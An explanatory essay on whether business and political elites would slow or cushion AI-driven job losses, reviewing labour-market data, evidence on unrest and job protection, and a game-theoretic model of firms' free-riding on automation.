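# Would elites manage a fast AI-driven economic transition, or would it be chaotic?

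## What a managed transition would mean, and how fast AI is displacing workers

In an AI-driven economic transition, artificial intelligence (AI) systems would take over a large share of the work that people now do for pay. If this happened quickly, many people could lose their incomes before finding other work. On one view, the heads of large firms and governments would fear unrest and slow the transition, or at least support those who lost their jobs. On another, competition would stop them, because a firm or country that held back would fall behind those that did not.

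Labour displacement is the loss of jobs or paid tasks because a machine or program now does the work. It includes a freelance translator who keeps working but loses half her commissions to a program, but not a bookkeeper who loses her job because her employer went bankrupt. Elites are the owners and senior managers of large firms, and senior politicians and officials. The word does not imply that these people act together, and whether they could is a large part of the dispute.

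In a managed transition, identifiable people set the pace of displacement or arrange support for displaced workers, and their plan holds. In a disorderly transition, no plan governs the pace or the support, or the plan breaks down. Neither term describes how fair the transition is. A government that closes an industry on schedule has managed the closure even if the workers end up poorer. A disorderly transition also need not involve riots.

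### Speed and management

The speed of a transition does not determine whether it is managed. A fast transition can be planned, as when a ministry closes its paper-processing offices within two years and gives every clerk a pension. Slow adoption is unplanned delay when it results from cost, reorganisation or technical limits, without any decision to protect jobs.

In February 2026, Citrini, a small research firm, alarmed financial markets with a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, and Akhil Rajan, a law student, reply in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* that friction and inertia will probably slow adoption outside a few sectors such as software. They point out that American telephone companies still had human operators some sixty years after automatic exchanges became possible.

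Some delay is harder to classify. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the political writer Richard Hanania on why a middle manager might keep staff whose reports a program could write. His reasons include wanting people to boss around and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. The second motive does protect jobs, but managers act on it separately, without a common plan.

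An observer who sees a calm labour market may credit elites with restraint that nobody exercised. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, writing for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, contrast a "runaway scenario" of widespread job loss with one in which regulation and public scepticism keep the effects "manageable". "Manageable" here means small, and although regulation may be part of a plan to keep the effects small, public scepticism usually is not.

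Where people do try to manage a transition, they have several kinds of tool. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington research institute, sorts policies on AI and work into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. On a plain reading of the names:

- A brake slows displacement itself. A no-layoff agreement between an employer and a union is one.
- A steer changes what kind of AI employers adopt, for example through a tax credit for tools that help nurses do more rather than replace them.
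- A buffer supports displaced workers without slowing displacement, as unemployment pay does.
- A shift moves people towards other work. A public course that retrains insurance clerks as electricians would qualify.

Brakes and buffers need keeping apart, because a government can be generous with buffers while doing nothing about the pace.

### Where displacement stood in late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI, citing a December Goldman Sachs note based on a Census Bureau survey. Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60%. The Census Bureau counts workplaces, so a dentist's office where the receptionist drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as a call centre that has handed most of its calls to a program. Since November 2025 the bureau has also asked a broader question, about use "in any business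 function", so the results can't be cleanly compared with earlier years.

Goldman's economists themselves regard adoption as a poor guide to automation. According to 赵's summary of their October report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, the adoption rate, then 23%, overstated automation because most of the workplaces using AI had not built it into every process where it would fit. In France, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in early 2026. The French figure leaves out the smallest firms, which probably explains more of the difference from the American figure than any French lead in adoption does.

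The most detailed American evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, a rating of how far a large language model could do the job's tasks, whether or not the employer has bought one. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Both figures probably overstate job growth, because a fixed set of firms includes only those that survived.

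Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. The Stanford team's best-known figure comes from comparing these changes. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so the figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and it opened mainly because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers in the same occupations.

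It is still unsettled how much of this is due to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argued that AI did not explain an earlier version of the Stanford results. The August revision addresses several rival explanations. The gap remains when the economists exclude technology firms and when they control for remote work or exposure to higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they control for education. Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings descriptive patterns and say that they cannot yet determine the cause.

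French employers have behaved similarly. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, the French central bank, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet contract terminations fell too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Hiring and terminations can both fall a good deal without changing the number of employees. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concluded in June 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, that no study could yet determine the total effect, because too little time had passed and firms' adoption was still modest.

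Canadian findings are mixed. Statistics Canada reported in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But Bank of Canada researchers found that unemployed people in highly exposed occupations have had growing trouble finding work, although workers in those occupations lose or leave jobs at about the same rate as others. The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, reports that the estimated gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers reached 13.9 percentage points in 2025, up from 2.2 points in 2015 to 2019. The earlier period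 ended three years before ChatGPT's release, the pandemic came in between, and the researchers did not attribute the whole change to AI.

Layoffs that companies publicly attribute to AI are a small part of the total. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 of them in the United States from May 2023 to October 2026. American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so the AI total equals about four days of layoffs at that rate. Lichtenberg notes that the count is too low in one respect, because it includes only announced cuts for which the company named AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and jobs left unfilled when people leave or retire. The count may also be too high in another respect, because chief executives often seem to use AI as an excuse for cuts they want to make anyway, as Kate Fortmueller of Georgia State University told Cameron.

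The monthly figures give some support to that suspicion. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over the summer, so much of the drop probably reflects what companies chose to announce.

In a fast, economy-wide transition, employment in exposed occupations would fall for workers of every age, and people would lose jobs at a visibly higher rate. Neither has happened in the American, French or Canadian figures. 中财网's *高盛研报：AI已悄然冲击美国年轻科技就业岗位* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that only 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year and that such firms were more than three times as likely to have added staff. This is weak evidence that AI creates jobs, since growing firms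 may be quicker to buy AI, but it is better evidence against mass replacement so far.

None of this shows that anyone is managing the transition, though. An employer can stop recruiting graduates without reaching an agreement with anyone. The applicants who lose out have no contract to defend and usually no union.

### The Goldman Sachs outlook

In their outlook for 2027, which Lichtenberg reported in November, Goldman's economists forecast continued low hiring and low firing through 2027, with no recession, before AI displacement starts to have "a larger impact in subsequent years". They observe that the layoff wave many people feared for 2026 did not come. New claims for unemployment benefit were averaging 195,000 a week, the lowest level on record.

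In a separate note, the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers. 赵 explains that, in past data, each 1% rise in productivity from new technology came with a cumulative rise of 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points in the rate of job loss and a fall of about 0.2 points in the hiring rate. Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%. Multiplying 15 by 0.6 gives the 9%, and multiplying 15 by 0.2 gives a further 3% drag on employment from slower hiring. The calculation also assumes that one very large productivity gain would affect employment in the same way as fifteen small ones.

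Briggs estimates that AI will displace nine per cent of workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade. If spread evenly, that would be about 125,000 a month, a small addition to the 1.6 million workers whom US employers already lay off each month. But Briggs expects the pace to be uneven. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his finding that companies have tended to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation, held steady in expansions but fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

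Briggs also examined 25 occupations, from photo processors to travel agents, that he chose because earlier technologies had hit them hard, so they are close to worst cases. Their employment fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by a further 4% for every point that the national unemployment rate rose. In 17 of the 25, employment fell more because people left or lost jobs than because employers hired less. The Stanford and French researchers found the reverse for AI. The data to late 2026 are not enough to tell whether AI works differently from those technologies or whether the hiring slowdown is an early stage, with more people still to leave or lose jobs.

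If Briggs is right about timing, any managed transition would face its hardest test in a weak economy. Displaced workers would be looking for jobs when few employers were hiring, governments would be spending the most on unemployment pay when tax revenue was falling, and firms that had promised to avoid layoffs would be under the greatest pressure to break that promise. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but that is only one month's figure, and it came after Goldman had published its outlook.

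### Five questions for each case

Employment figures alone cannot settle whether anyone is managing a transition. That takes evidence about particular people and agreements, and the same five questions apply to a port, a coalfield or a national economy:

1. Who tried to set the pace of displacement, or to arrange the support?
2. By what means did they try? They may have used a law, a contract, money or force, and slowing the machines is a different undertaking from paying the people they replace.
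3. Did the arrangement hold once it became expensive, or once a rival could gain by ignoring it?
4. Who paid? The answer may include people outside the agreement, such as customers, taxpayers and young people whom nobody hired.
5. What ended it? Some arrangements finish their work, and others collapse while workers still depend on them.

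## Why firms and governments might slow job losses to avoid unrest

The main argument for expecting restraint is self-interest. Large job losses raise the risk of strikes, riots and radical politics, which threaten business owners' property and politicians' positions. Owners and politicians can see this coming, so they have a reason to act before it happens, even if they don't care about the workers.

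However, the argument leaves open how firms and governments would respond to the threat of unrest. A worried government could slow the layoffs, but it could instead pay the people who lost their jobs or hire more police, and neither would slow job losses.

### Dimon and Huang at Davos

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, made this argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2026. Computer Weekly's *JPMorgan CEO urges slowdown of AI roll-out to ‘save society’* reports that he imagined driverless vehicles replacing America's two million commercial truck drivers all at once, forcing people who earned $150,000 a year into jobs paying $25,000. "You will have civil unrest, so phase it in," he said. Most American truck drivers earn far less than $150,000, but his argument depends only on a steep fall in pay.

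Jamie Dimon said of a government order not to lay off large numbers of people, "We would agree if we have to do that to save society" (Umoh, 2026, *Jamie Dimon says government should have power to intervene*). Some headlines presented this as support for a ban, but he had attached a large condition to it. *Jamie Dimon hesitates to criticize Trump* (Isidore and Egan) reports that he went on to describe a milder approach he would prefer, in which local authorities offer a company incentives to retrain people, slow down and provide income assistance. Taxpayers would bear much of the cost of this approach.

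Dimon said of AI, "You're not going to slow it down," and he expected JPMorgan to have fewer employees in five years. He also worried about losing business to faster rivals. A month later he told investors that the bank was deploying AI aggressively and had "huge redeployment" plans for staff whose work AI took over, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement*. JPMorgan can reduce job losses on its own by offering those people other jobs. Delaying automation on its own would be harder, because competitors could benefit from the bank's restraint without slowing down themselves.

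His remarks are good evidence that at least one very powerful employer foresees unrest, but much weaker evidence that he would act on that fear, because he gives up nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical order.

Reuters' *Jobs jobs jobs the AI mantra in Davos* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI would bring more jobs and higher pay for tradespeople such as plumbers and electricians. Other executives at Davos also thought new jobs would replace the ones that disappeared. Nvidia profits from rapid adoption, so Huang has an interest in optimism, though he could still be right. The more executives agree with him, the weaker the argument that firms will slow job losses, because someone who expects AI to create jobs sees no unrest to prevent and might change his mind only after the losses had become large.

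### Whether job losses lead to unrest

Some of the best long-run evidence on unrest concerns budget cuts rather than layoffs. In *Austerity and anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth studied 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. They counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in each country and year, using a dataset built from New York Times reports. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when government spending rose, 2.7 in years when it was cut by more than 3% of national income, and about 4 when the cuts were 5% or more. Tax rises made little difference to the number of incidents.

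Budget cuts often come in bad economic times, which might themselves cause unrest, so the two economists controlled for growth and unemployment. Because governments tend to follow their neighbours, they also looked separately at the part of each country's cuts that its neighbours' earlier budget policies predicted. The link between cuts and unrest remained.

Ponticelli and Voth estimate that spending cuts raise unrest more than a weak economy does. In a country of ten million people whose economy is shrinking by 2%, increasing the cut from 1% to 10% of national income raises the expected number of incidents from 0.1 to 1 a year. If the cut stays at 1% but the economy shrinks by 10%, the number rises only to 0.27. People seem to protest more readily over losses imposed by a government than over losses from a weak economy. If that also holds for AI, keeping up benefits might do more to prevent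 unrest than slowing layoffs would.

Paying for those benefits could be difficult, though. Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue. If a government lost much of this income while more people needed support, it would be under pressure to make the kind of cuts that tend to cause protests.

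Evidence from China is closer to the labour market. In *The Political Economy Consequences of China's Export Slowdown*, Campante, Chor and Li (2019) compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, after world trade weakened in the 2010s. Prefectures that happened to make goods for which foreign demand fell sharply had more strikes. The increase was 16% of the median for a loss of about $841 in exports per worker, according to *How China's Political System Responds to Social Unrest in Economic Slowdowns*, a summary of the later published version by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. Many of the strikers wanted unpaid wages. A clerk who is paid in full and then replaced by a program has a different grievance, and she can't strike because she no longer has a job.

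The same study offers some of the clearest evidence that unrest threatens people in office. Among prefectures with similar export losses, Beijing was more likely to transfer the party secretary, the top local official, where there were more strikes. The transfer was usually sideways and early, which hurt the official's chances of promotion. In democracies the threat is less certain. Ponticelli and Voth cite earlier research which found that governments that cut spending typically did not lose votes. Dorrell points out that German unemployment was just over 30% when Hitler took power in 1933, but unemployment was only one of several causes of his rise. Unrest can also threaten property. In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers broke threshing machines.

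### Executives and officials who protected jobs

If elites respond to political danger, some firms should employ more people than their business requires. *The Cost of Political Connections* (Schoar, 2018) describes such a case in France, which Schoar studied with Marianne Bertrand, Francis Kramarz and David Thesmar. Between 1987 and 2002, former civil servants made up 11% of the chief executives in their sample but controlled more than 60% of publicly traded assets. In election years, firms run by politically connected executives added more jobs, opened more plants and closed fewer of them than other firms. The difference was largest in cities where the vote was close.

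These firms got no noticeably larger subsidies or tax breaks in return. Those with a larger share of their workforce in contested cities had a lower return on assets, and according to the published abstract of *The Cost of Political Connections*, profitability also fell when a connected executive took over. Schoar suspects that the executives were improving their own standing among politicians at the company's expense.

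So the heads of large listed companies can protect jobs for political reasons, even when it costs their shareholders money. But these executives were helping politicians win elections, which is a different motive from fear of riots. Their efforts to protect jobs also followed the electoral calendar. If a plant stays open until the vote but closes the following spring, the job losses are only delayed by a few months.

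Wen (2022), in *State Employment as a Strategy of Autocratic Control in China*, examined state hiring from 2002 to 2009, when conflict between Uyghur separatists and the government in Xinjiang, in the far west, raised fears of unrest elsewhere. After years with many incidents in Xinjiang, state-owned firms in counties outside the region with Uyghur residents hired more men from ethnic minorities, the group that officials considered most likely to take part in unrest. The effect was small relative to total state employment, but in counties where the Uyghur share of the population was one standard deviation higher, it equalled 22.6% of the state-firm jobs held by minority men. Wen calculates that the firms behaved as if they were receiving a subsidy worth 26% of these men's wages. No violence had broken out in those counties, so the hiring looks preventive.

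She also explains why a government might prefer jobs to cash. Someone with a job has a wage to lose by joining a protest. Other people may resent payments to men of working age, whereas a wage looks earned. Cash payments are also more open to fraud, because a factory manager can easily check whether an employee has turned up. In one survey in Liaoning province, 80% of people drawing unemployment insurance had other income that should have disqualified them.

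Private firms in China seem less inclined than state firms to protect jobs. *Labor Unrest and State-owned Enterprises* finds that state firms add jobs after labour unrest nearby, at the expense of productivity, while other firms do not react. *The Political Economy of Labor Employment Decisions* finds that when sales fall, state firms cut their labour costs less than other firms do, especially under politically connected managers. Such managers make little difference at other firms. These findings are a reason to doubt that fear of unrest alone would restrain American companies. The Chinese state can tell its own firms to hire and can cover the cost, whereas a private firm pays for the extra workers itself and gets only a small share of the benefit from the resulting calm. The French executives are a partial exception, but they had unusually close ties to government.

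*Building Jobs* (Qiu, 2026) studies Chinese cities where factories adopted many industrial robots. Manufacturing employment fell in these cities, but economic growth did not. Construction employment then rose, and rose more where labour unrest had increased. City governments control the supply of urban land, so they can create construction work by selling plots to developers and spending the revenue on infrastructure.

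Officials in these cities allowed factories to adopt robots and cushioned the job losses with construction work. The cushion was small. Qiu reports that after the export slowdown, construction made up for 7.6% of the lost factory jobs. The cities that had suffered most from the slowdown and sold the most land were later more likely to see protests by people who had paid for flats that developers never finished. Qiu calls this link suggestive, but if it is real, some officials reduced unrest among factory workers in a way that later caused unrest among home buyers.

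### India's refusal of driverless cars

India has come closer to deliberately slowing automation to protect jobs. In July 2017 its road transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said the country would not allow driverless cars because they would cause unemployment (Press Trust of India, *Driverless cars will not be allowed in India*, 2017). He repeated this two years later, saying "till I am there, I shall not allow driverless cars in India" (Press Trust of India, *Won't allow driverless cars in India*). He put the number of drivers at 4 million and the shortage at 2.5 million, yet spoke of saving 10 million jobs.

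Gadkari's refusal to allow driverless cars appeared to stand as of November 2026. He restated it in September 2025, according to Jha's *Transport Minister Nitin Gadkari Says He Won't Allow Driverless Cars In India* (2025). India did move to support the underlying technology in 2026. In June it removed radio licensing for car radar and for communication between vehicles, as Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology* describes. In August the ministry proposed making such communication compulsory in all vehicles by October 2028, according to The Week's *Forget E20, Gadkari now wants cars that talk to each other* (2026). Both measures also serve cars with drivers, and neither permits driverless cars. In November, Gadkari was still a minister and was promoting app-based driving as a source of employment, according to IANS's *Gadkari urges states to adopt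 motor vehicle aggregator guidelines* (2026).

India's refusal to allow driverless cars is easy to maintain, though. Murali (2023), in *Government will never allow driverless cars in India, Gadkari says*, observes that poor lane markings, inconsistent signs and bad driving would hinder the technology there anyway, so some of the delay may come from road conditions rather than a decision to protect jobs. India has not yet had to maintain the policy while a company offers cars that work well on its roads and a rival country visibly gains from them. Gadkari also talks about livelihoods rather than riots, so the case shows that a politician was willing to block a technology to save jobs, but not that he did so out of fear of unrest.

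### Police and cash instead of slower automation

Elites who fear unrest may prefer to suppress it. After the export slowdown, Chinese prefectures increased spending on public security by about 2% for each standard deviation of lost exports, and social spending by 1.7%. Campante and colleagues found that richer prefectures leaned more towards social spending, which suggests that officials choose the gentler method when they can afford it. But this preference is not dependable. The Chinese government, whose state firms had hired minority men in the 2000s, greatly escalated its measures in Xinjiang from 2018 and drew international condemnation.

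Others would rather pay people than slow job losses. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income", and Sam Altman of OpenAI argued in 2016 for unconditionally giving people enough to live on (Fore, 2026, *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon says he welcomes government ban on mass-firing people*). Both men lead companies that develop AI, and such payments would let them develop it as fast as they liked.

Wen's reasons for preferring jobs to cash are a partial reply, but the Chinese governments in these studies mostly created new jobs instead of preserving the old ones. Overall, fear of unrest seems a fairly good reason to expect help for workers who lose their jobs, but a poor reason to expect slower job losses. Even the remedies Dimon listed at Davos, which included retraining, relocation, income assistance and early retirement, were mostly ways to help displaced workers. Some of these measures would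 still count as a managed transition if they lasted.

### Unemployed professionals

Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of political instability, thinks job losses among lawyers are more politically dangerous than job losses among truck drivers. In his account, poor and angry people rarely overthrow a government without organisers, who tend to be educated people shut out of the positions they expected to reach. He calls these organisers "counter-elites", and he considers an excess of educated young people the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011.

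Turchin expects lawyers who lose out in the job market to supply radical movements with leaders. America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and about 4 in 2010. Starting salaries for new law graduates fall into two clusters, with about a quarter of graduates near $190,000, about half near $60,000, and almost nobody in between. Many in the lower group owe $160,000 or more. Turchin also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work.

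If Turchin is right, elites have more to fear from AI than from earlier machines, and so more reason to act. They would also find the people affected harder to placate, because retraining might satisfy a clerk who wants a steady wage but offers little to someone who had planned on a career in politics. Turchin has "no confidence" that a polarised American political system would adopt the necessary measures.

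There are reasons to doubt the forecast. When a reader objected that America lacks a large cohort of angry young people, Turchin agreed that the most "dangerous" age group is shrinking, though he does not consider age the most important cause. An estimate of how much legal work AI could do is also a weak guide to how many lawyers will lose their jobs. Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in American payroll data that employment has fallen among young people in exposed occupations, who are roughly the kind of people Turchin has in mind.

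### Workers whom elites no longer need

Turchin also gives the example of American horses, whose number fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines replaced them. Horses had no social power, so replacing them caused no unrest. If people have power partly because others need their work, automation could weaken firms' and governments' fear of unrest, and the argument that they would slow job losses depends on that fear.

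Jan Kulveit and colleagues develop this objection in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that economies and states serve people partly because they rely on people's labour and cooperation, and that this incentive would fade as AI took over people's roles. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar danger the "intelligence curse", by analogy with governments that live on oil revenue and so have little reason to invest in their citizens.

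In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks how quickly welfare and democracy would erode if AI did nearly all human work. On the most cynical view, they survive only because workers could otherwise strike or revolt, so both would end soon after the jobs did. Consumers could not prevent this by refusing to buy, because a small group of owners could do the consuming instead. On the most hopeful view, societies share more as they grow richer and would continue to do so.

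Leicht expects something in between. Habit and shared values would keep the institutions going for some years. Then the owners would stop feeling that they might one day need help themselves, and would begin to question why they were paying. This could happen even if the sums were small. He points to the United States, which cut its foreign aid despite being the richest country in history. By the time the cuts reached people at home, those people would no longer have the leverage to reverse them.

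One reply is that full automation is not close, and Leicht himself does not expect it in the foreseeable future. As long as AI does only part of the work, employers still need the rest of their staff, and governments still need the tax on those workers' wages. Governments could become less dependent on that revenue if they switched to taxing AI companies, but they would then have more reason to listen to those companies, a risk that Dorrell also raises.

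People also do not need a job to cause unrest. General strikes made up only about 13% of the incidents that Ponticelli and Voth counted. Riots and demonstrations were far more common, and unemployed people can take part in both. They can also vote. Surveillance and autonomous weapons might make protest easier to control, but that change is separate from job loss and could come earlier or later.

The objection is therefore stronger for the distant future than for the next few years. Workers would have the most leverage while most of them still had jobs, but the danger would seem remote then. If Leicht is right, they would have to win any lasting protection during that period.

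## Why competition might prevent restraint

A firm that keeps workers it could replace with AI has to pay their wages. If its restraint helps to prevent unrest, or keeps people earning and spending, its rivals benefit too without paying anything. Each firm therefore has a reason to leave restraint to the others, which economists call free-riding. As a result, firms might fail to hold back even if collective restraint would make every one of them better off.

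Falk and Tsoukalas model this problem in their March 2026 paper, *The AI Layoff Trap*. In their model, the benefit that firms share is customers. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the money they stop spending would have gone to firms other than the one that dismissed them.

### A worked example with five firms

The model describes one industry in which every firm has the same number of tasks and decides what share of them to automate. Four quantities matter:

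- *s* is the saving per task, meaning the wage minus what the AI costs.
- *ℓ* is the spending that the whole industry loses when a firm automates one task. It is larger when displaced workers recover less of their income and when they used to spend more of it in the industry.
- *N* is the number of firms, which divide the industry's sales equally.
- *k* sets the cost of integrating AI into the business. Automating a share *x* of tasks costs *kx*²/2 per task position, so each further task is harder to automate than the last.

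A firm that automates one more task saves *s*. The industry loses *ℓ* in sales, but the firm loses only *ℓ/N* because it makes one *N*th of the industry's sales. Integrating the task also costs *kx*, where *x* is the share of tasks automated. The firm stops automating when the saving equals the two costs, *s* = *ℓ/N* + *kx*, so it automates a share *x* = (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k*. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of *ℓ* and choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

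Suppose the wage is 1 and AI does the same task for 0.3, so the saving *s* is 0.7. A displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost wage and would have spent half of the remaining 0.7 in the industry, so the lost spending *ℓ* is 0.35. Suppose also that *k* is 1 and there are five firms. Each firm counts only its own fifth of the lost spending, 0.07, so it automates 0.7 − 0.07, or 63% of its tasks. If the firms decided together, they would automate 0.7 − 0.35, or 35%.

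When every firm automates the same share *x*, the profit gain per task position, compared with no automation, is (*s* − *ℓ*)*x* − *kx*²/2. This is about 0.061 at 35% automation but only 0.022 at 63%, so competition costs the firms nearly two-thirds of the gain they could have had. Workers also lose more, about 44% of their combined income instead of about a quarter.

A single firm still can't improve matters by holding back. This table gives its profit gain for each combination of choices:

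| | Other four automate 35% | Other four automate 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.017 |
| Firm automates 63% | 0.100 | 0.022 |

Whatever the others do, the firm earns more at 63%. If it alone holds back, it ends up worse off than before anyone automated, because it loses sales as overall spending falls and forgoes much of the saving. Every firm can understand the problem, see the whole table, and still choose 63%. Dimon's remarks at Davos fit this pattern, since he would accept an order that bound everyone but worried about faster rivals.

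### Applying the model to unrest

Falk and Tsoukalas do not discuss unrest, but their arithmetic is easy to extend to it. Suppose that each automated task adds *ℓ* to the expected cost of strikes, riots and hostile laws, split equally among *N* firms. Each firm again counts only its own share, *ℓ/N*, so with the same numbers the firms automate 63% of tasks when they would jointly prefer 35%.

Unrest probably makes free-riding worse, because its costs spread well beyond one industry. With 1,000 firms and the same *ℓ*, each would automate 69.97% of its tasks, almost the same as the 70% it would choose if unrest cost nothing. Even an executive who feared riots would have almost no business reason to keep a particular clerk.

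The extension assumes that every lost job adds the same amount of damage, but a few layoffs may cause no trouble while a mass layoff in one town causes a great deal. A town's only large employer might therefore limit layoffs out of self-interest. A national government also suffers far more of the damage from unrest than any one company does.

### Why most remedies fail in the model

Falk and Tsoukalas test whether several policies change a firm's decision to automate the next task. A universal basic income does not, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they have lost a job, so it raises the industry's sales by a fixed amount. The firm still saves 0.7 by automating another task, its share of the lost spending is still 0.07, and it still automates 63% of its tasks. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever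 the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same.

Giving workers a share of profits helps somewhat, because they spend part of it in the industry. But no firm would do this voluntarily, since it would get back only a fraction of each dollar in sales. Severance pay also helps only partly, unless it replaces all the lost spending.

Retraining can do more. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their lost wages instead of 30%, *ℓ* would fall to 0.20. Firms would automate 66% of tasks, but the joint optimum would rise to 50%, so the gap would shrink from 28 points to 16. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on automation solves the problem, but by their own formula, the gap would also disappear if every displaced worker found an equally well-paid job. They doubt that this will happen, because workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

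The tax works because it charges each firm for the harm it does to the others. The right rate is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), which is 0.28 per automated task in the example. The firm already loses 0.07 per automated task, so its total loss becomes 0.35, and it automates 35% of its tasks without having to trust anyone. The tax therefore limits automation, whereas a basic income only softens its effects.

Firms might still oppose the tax. At 35% automation, each would pay 0.098 per task position, more than the 0.061 it would gain from automating less. Unless the government returned the money, the firms would be worse off than if they had automated 63% and paid no tax. If the government gave the money to displaced workers instead, only half would come back to the industry as sales. So a government that wanted the firms' support might have to return most of the revenue to them, leaving less for the workers.

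Taxing AI also poses practical difficulties. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that it is hard to define which activities count as AI, that companies may move activity to places with lower taxes, and that a tax could hold back innovation. Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax authority could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records. That seems plausible for a call centre that replaces 500 agents, but much less so for an office where everyone's work changes a little.

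Some governments could start by removing tax advantages that automation already has. In her 2024 speech *Crisis Amplifier?*, Gita Gopinath, then second-in-command at the International Monetary Fund, named the United States, Germany and Singapore among the places that tax labour-replacing software and equipment more lightly than the kinds that help workers. She did not want a special tax on AI, though several American politicians have proposed versions of one.

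### Prices and spending outside the industry

In the basic model, a firm produces the same amount however much it automates, so lower costs never lead to more output. The economist Brian Albrecht objects to this kind of reasoning in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). He was answering the Citrini scenario, not Falk and Tsoukalas, but his points apply to both. When automation makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left for other things. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose.

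Falk and Tsoukalas consider AI that produces more per task than a person. They find that firms then automate even more, each hoping to take sales from the others, but none gains an advantage because they all do it. They measure everything in money, which they acknowledge understates what buyers gain when prices fall. So their finding that workers and owners both lose does not show that society as a whole loses, because the same people may be paying less for what they buy.

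Cheaper goods would not necessarily prevent unrest, though, because lower prices may not satisfy people who have lost their salaries. ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics publication, describes a model that predicts falling prices, about $2 trillion in extra output and the loss of about 20 million American jobs.

Albrecht also argues that one person's lost revenue is another person's saving, and that the owners who receive the savings will spend or invest them. Falk and Tsoukalas allow for some of this. By their formula, if owners spent half of their profits in the industry, the five firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, while the joint optimum would stay at 35%. But their model treats the money that firms pay for AI as leaving the industry, whereas Albrecht would count what it then pays for, including new data centres and the people who build them. The model also leaves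 out an opposing effect, the spending that other industries lose when a clerk is dismissed.

These objections make it hard to say how large *ℓ* is, or even whether lost spending is a serious problem. They weaken the free-riding argument less, because it requires only that firms do one another some substantial harm. Unrest could be such a harm even if total spending never fell.

### Agreements between firms

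Firms could try to agree on how much to automate, and an agreement among some of them would help a little. If four of the five firms chose their level of automation jointly, Falk and Tsoukalas's formula implies that they would automate 42% of their tasks and gain 0.044 each, twice what they gain with no agreement. The fifth firm would still automate 63% and would gain 0.081. Each member would have a reason to leave, because it would then gain 0.051, even after the remaining three automated more in response.

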